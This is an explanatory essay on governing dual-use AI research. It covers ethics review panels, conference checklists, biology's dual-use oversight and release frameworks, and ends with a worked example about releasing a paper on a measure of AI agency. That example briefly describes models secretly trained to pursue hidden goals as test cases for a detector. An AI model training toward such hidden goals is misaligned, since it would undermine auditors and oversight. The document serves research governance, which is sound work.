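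Universities in the United States have institutional review boards, committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-term effects of applying the findings, and many decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve human participants. A university group could therefore start training more persistent agents without anyone asking about misuse.

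Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how an AI institute at the university releases grants only to applicants who complete the review:

1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, in which they name the risks to society and explain what they will do about them.
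2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on merit.
3. At least two members of a panel read each of these proposals. One knows the field and the other brings a different perspective. The panel includes academics from medicine, philosophy, sociology and computer science.
4. The panel asks some applicants to respond to its concerns, more than once if necessary.
5. The panel recommends whether to fund the project, and the institute decides.

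In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design. This is modest evidence that the review works, because 12 projects did not reply, a few researchers had applied partly because of the review, and nobody knows what the others would have done without it. The panel's support for all 41 projects is consistent with its aim of improving projects, but doesn't show whether it would stop a dangerous one.

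The applicants for one of the small grants made the same argument that MacDermott and colleagues use to defend publishing MEG. They wanted to build remote-sensing models for sustainability research, and acknowledged that authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance. They considered the added risk minor because those states could already collect the data to train their own. The panel replied that the applicants were assuming that misusers would prefer other data and models, and that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it.

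Bernstein and colleagues noticed that applicants often listed risks only to argue that they were unlikely. They changed the instructions so that applicants also had to say how they would reduce each risk. Under such a rule, a group proposing to develop an agency measure could point out that bad actors can already train for harmful goals, but it would also need to offer a way to reduce the risk. It could promise, for example, to test whether the measure adds anything to ordinary reward training. The drawback is that some risks are negligible, and a panel that always expects a remedy may get restrictions that protect nobody.

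By late 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Deliberate misuse came up in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. In one, researchers planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised that someone could use it to design poisons, a danger that Urbina and colleagues demonstrated. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. This shows that a review can make researchers examine a danger more closely, though the account comes from the people who run the review.

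Every proposal considered for funding under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, went through an ethics review, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look. German research institutions have committees for ethics in security-relevant research. A progress report from the DFG, the country's main research funder, describes the committees' work and checklists.

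A form that asks researchers about the effects of their work may achieve little on its own. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funders mostly ask about benefits to the public, so applicants have little reason to mention harms. When a British funder required nanoscience applicants to list risks, most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety.

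Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues for acting early because AI is difficult to govern. He recommends checklists, pre-registration (recording a research plan in advance) and ethics committees suited to AI. Pre-registration would suit agency measures well. Before starting, a group could state how much a measure would have to improve training before they would withhold the training method. Having stated this threshold, they would find it harder to change after a year's work.

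Early review can miss dangers that only the results reveal. When it is a condition of a grant, it also does not cover company researchers who need no grant, such as some of those who developed GD.

### At submission

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, must complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. In one question, authors must say whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The question does not cover methods, so researchers who invent a measure of agency could answer that it does not apply to their formula.

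NeurIPS also recruits ethics reviewers. It asked those for the 2026 conference to take up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August (NeurIPS, 2026). In recent years, ethics reviewers have seen only papers that somebody flagged, and have advised on acceptance without deciding it. An ordinary reviewer who sees an agency measure as a safety tool may never flag it. Many authors have already posted their papers online by July, so rejecting a paper then would not keep its contents secret.

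The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required impact statements since 2024, but its template includes a standard sentence that authors can use if they think no consequence needs highlighting. Authors can therefore comply without considering misuse.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends changes at this stage and earlier. The organisation is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

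| Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report what the work contributes, its possible consequences and the computing power it used |
| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify dangers |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences |
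| Conferences and journals | Have a separate group assess the danger itself |

The separation in the last two rows is the most useful idea. If reviewers reject papers because of the dangers their authors admit, authors will learn to admit fewer. Partnership on AI therefore wants ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risks, and a separate group from several disciplines to decide whether a risky paper needs changes. That group could ask authors to remove details, publish in stages or give the code only to vetted people.

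A separate group would be hard to staff, however. AI conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers, and few people know both how to train a language model agent and how a criminal group might use one.

Partnership on AI also advises authors to focus on what their own work adds, and to cite earlier papers for dangers that a whole field shares. Following this advice would make statements on agency measures better than a general warning about powerful AI. But it could hide a small improvement that makes a harmful technology practical for the first time. The organisation wants the separate group to watch for such cases.

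### At release

By the time a paper is ready, its authors usually make the remaining decisions themselves, sometimes with their employer. Some companies review research internally, but the Partnership on AI notes that they rarely publish the details. It can also be hard to tell whether a company withholds code because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

Authors can release different parts of their work separately. In its online guidance, Partnership on AI distinguishes between insights, data, models, code and an interface that lets people use a system without downloading it. It also says authors can time a release by waiting until safeguards exist, publishing in stages, naming a date in advance, setting a date to reconsider, or waiting for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing. Waiting until a rival is close to publishing makes sense for an agency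 measure, because most of the benefit of secrecy disappears once somebody else publishes, but it works only if the authors know what their rivals are doing.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing counterfactual risk. They designed it for open-weight foundation models, which are models that people can adapt to many purposes. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would cause harm and how.
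2. Establish how much of this risk exists without the release.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much the release adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research on misuse of open models skipped some of these steps. The impact statement for MEG covers only the first two.

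The framework has no threshold for acceptable added risk and no method for weighing that risk against the benefits. Two groups could therefore agree on every answer in all six steps and still make different decisions.

### How biologists handle dual-use research

Biology has a more formal system for dual-use research of concern, the subset of dual-use research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Under a US policy issued in 2024, researchers had to check whether their project involved listed pathogens or toxins and could produce certain listed results, such as making a disease deadlier, helping it resist treatment, or enabling it to infect new species. If the project met both conditions, their institution reviewed it and drew up a plan to reduce the risk, which the government agency funding the work had to approve. An institution that broke the rules could lose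 federal funding.

Biologists have to compare a project with a list, and somebody else reviews it if it matches. AI researchers have no comparable requirement, so a researcher who develops a measure of agency decides whether there is anything to review. Biology's system also begins before the experiment, whereas NeurIPS reviews only finished work.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 US policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend funding in the meantime for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The 2024 policy still shows how a list-based system works, but it is not a reliable guide to what American laboratories must do today.

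Biology's oversight system also has gaps outside the United States. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern. They add that biologists can avoid some journals' stricter checks by posting a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Experts can find it hard to settle on advice about even a single paper. The United States' biosecurity advisory board once recommended removing details from a paper, then reversed its advice after receiving a revised version. Partnership on AI suggests that the AI community consider creating something similar to this board.

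### Screening preprints with language models

Sharma and colleagues tested whether software could find biology preprints that should be reviewed more closely. They collected 52,713 preprints posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them to 2,361 by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent papers three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more lethal. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

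The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23 per cent. A keyword search had already removed more than 95 per cent of the original collection of biology preprints, leaving 2,361. If the same share of those were flagged, they would make up about 1 per cent of the original collection. A flag does not mean that a paper is dangerous, because many of the flagged studies have ordinary public health aims and the researchers had no large set of expert judgements to compare with the model's.

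The scores were also unstable. For nine of the 17 criteria, the model's three attempts agreed too little to support even tentative conclusions. When Sharma and colleagues gave the screened papers to a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, the average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. This sixfold difference means that the choice of model could largely determine how many papers get flagged, although the researchers present the scores as evidence that the method can separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

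As a check, they also scored 500 random papers from a preprint server that covers computer science, physics and mathematics, and the average was 0.001. They wanted a low average because the criteria concern biology, but it also means that a paper on training dangerous AI agents would probably pass such a screen easily.

Someone could write criteria for AI research, but screening for rare dangers produces many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 AI preprints are dangerous, and that a screen catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 18 dangerous papers and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings will be correct. Experts would have to read more than a thousand papers to find the 18, which anyone could already have downloaded. A screen would be more useful if it ran before a paper appeared and a flag only meant that authors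 had to answer a few more questions.

### Why AI research has no list of concern

Biologists can list pathogens because each is a specific thing with known effects, but an AI method can have very different effects depending on how people use it. Stanford HAI reports that Stanford's reviewers found it more productive to examine where people would use a technology than to examine the technology alone. For example, an agency score that an auditor uses as a safety check can also be used by a developer as a training target.

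Partnership on AI suggests factors that could place AI research at a higher risk level, including making an activity vastly more scalable, departing radically from common designs, and enabling the impersonation of people. None of the factors on its list clearly covers a measure of goal-directedness. The list dates from 2021, before people widely used language models as agents, so this may be an oversight that is easy to correct.

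But a good entry for agency is hard to write. An entry covering all research that makes AI agents more persistent would include much of what AI companies do every day. An entry covering only scores for goal-directedness would include MEG but leave out ordinary training with sparse rewards, which may do more to produce goal-directed systems.

The field also has no obvious body to draw up a list. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) says publication norms are hard to set because AI research, development and funding are fragmented. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are real, as the argument over interpretability showed. A government could impose a list without their agreement, but it would need their help to keep the list up to date.

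Lists have drawbacks even where experts agree on them. Sharma and colleagues observe that oversight built around known pathogens can miss new proteins designed by AI. Bad actors can also use a public list to learn where to look. For AI, a short set of questions whose answers can trigger a review would probably work better than a list of forbidden topics. For example, authors could say whether their method improves an agent's performance on long tasks, and whether the improvement carries over to models that anyone can download.

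### Rules for models

Most formal guidance on AI misuse concerns models. In July 2024 and January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published drafts of voluntary guidance on the misuse of foundation models. NIST advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, and confirm that the risk is under control before deployment. A developer could use an agency measure in this process, but the guidance has no procedure for deciding whether to publish one.

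The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also focus on what a company's own models can do. For example, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered the worst-case tests of GPT-OSS-120B, it had to judge whether the retrained model was too dangerous, but not how much the published account of the retraining would help someone else.

Concentrating on models makes sense because a model can do harm directly, a company can test it before release, and far fewer organisations train frontier models than write papers. But a method can improve many models, including those of companies without a safety framework. If a university group publishes a training method and a foreign start-up applies it, the paper may never come under any of these rules.

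### Assessing an invented paper

Suppose a university group has invented a measure of agency that works on large language models. Scoring a model takes an hour on one machine. In tests, the measure flagged 45 of 50 models that the group had secretly trained to pursue a goal, and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 others.

The group also used the measure to fine-tune a small open-weight model. Before training, the model completed 30 per cent of a set of long office tasks it had not seen. A copy trained on ordinary rewards completed 40 per cent, and a copy trained with the measure completed 46 per cent. The best model that anyone can download completes 60 per cent.

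The group could publish the definition, the code, the test environments, the fine-tuning recipe and the trained weights. For each item, the group asks who would gain from it, how much it would add to what they already have, what defenders would gain, whether the release could be reversed, and which safeguard fits.

The group should publish the definition. Auditors gain most, because they cannot use or criticise a measure they do not know. The group has evidence that the definition works, although its false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would be a problem for a regulator who wanted to restrict models based on a score. Bad actors could train on the definition, but they can already use ordinary rewards. The group could not withdraw the definition or restrict it for long.

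Suppose the group's code takes an hour to compute each score. That is acceptable for a single check, but training might need 2,000 scores, which would take 83 days on one machine. Suppose the group has also written a version that takes a minute per score, which would cut this to 33 hours. The group can publish the slow version and hold back the fast one. Someone with only the slow version could rent more machines, but would pay about sixty times as much for the scoring. Partnership on AI makes a similar distinction between training code for a single processor and code that anyone can easily run on hundreds. The protection may not last, because a good engineer could speed up the slow version.

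The group has written test environments for 80 office tasks and 20 simulated crimes, such as moving money out of a company's account. Other researchers need the tasks to check the results. But OpenAI's researchers had trouble assembling enough data to train for cyberattacks, so realistic criminal tasks could be valuable to bad actors. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* similarly warns that benchmarks for dangerous biology could show malicious users which models suit them best.

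The group can publish 60 office tasks and share the other 20, along with the simulated crimes, only with government institutes and vetted auditors. It withholds the 20 office tasks for a different reason, which is to leave auditors with tasks that developers couldn't have trained on. The group can't recall published tasks, but it can write new ones, so a mistake here is partly reversible.

Whether to publish the fine-tuning recipe is the hardest decision. The model improved by 16 percentage points, but 10 of those points came from ordinary rewards and only 6 from the measure. Developers with many tasks and large budgets would gain most from the recipe, but a criminal group that can fine-tune a model would also gain, and could apply it to the best model it can download. Auditors need to know that training on the measure works, but they gain little from the recipe itself. The research group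 can report the size of the improvement, share the recipe with a government institute that can check it, and set a date six months later to reconsider publishing it. To avoid losing credit, the group can publish a cryptographic hash of the recipe, a short code that does not reveal the contents but lets the group prove later that it had written them.

The trained weights add little for a bad actor, because the small model completes 46 per cent of the tasks and anyone can already download one that completes 60 per cent. Researchers could use the weights to test whether other measures detect a goal-directed model. The group can let vetted researchers query the model through an online service, which it can shut down if something goes wrong. If the group could not afford to run a service, publishing the weights would be a reasonable alternative.

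| Item | What it adds for bad actors | What defenders gain | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Little | A great deal | No | Publish |
| Code | Little if slow, more if fast | A great deal from the slow version | No | Publish the slow version |
| Test environments | Little from office tasks, more from simulated crimes | A way to check results and test new models | Partly | Publish 60 tasks, restrict 40 |
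| Fine-tuning recipe | A modest gain that may carry over to better models | Little | No | Withhold for six months, then reconsider |
| Trained weights | Very little | A model for testing other measures | Only through an online service | Restrict, or publish if a service costs too much |

The group also has to consider the items together. Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that publishes only the parts of its research it considers harmless, and a student who then works out the rest. A capable team might be able to rebuild the recipe from the definition, the slow code and 60 tasks. The group can test this by giving the public items to an outside team, or to AI agents, and timing them. If they succeed in a week, withholding the recipe achieves almost nothing and makes it harder for others to check the paper.

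The group has evidence for several of its answers, including those on the measure's accuracy, its running time, the 6-point gain over ordinary rewards and the comparison with models people can download. Others are judgements, because the group does not know how many bad actors would use the recipe, whether a gain on office tasks would carry over to crime or to a larger model, or whether a regulator would act on a high score. The decision on the recipe depends heavily on these judgements, while the decision to publish the definition depends on them fairly little because the definition adds so little to ordinary rewards.

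Better evidence could change either decision. If training with ordinary rewards had also reached 46 per cent, the group would have no good reason to withhold the recipe. If it had reached only 31 per cent, the measure would account for nearly all the improvement, and the group might give the definition to auditors some months before everyone else.

Existing procedures would not have led the group to all these decisions. A panel like Stanford's could have asked for the comparison with ordinary rewards before the work began. The NeurIPS question about safeguards would cover the weights and perhaps the test environments, if the group thought they carried a high risk of misuse. NIST's guidance and the company frameworks are about models. None of these procedures would require the group to decide separately about the recipe, the item with the most uncertain risk and the least benefit to defenders.
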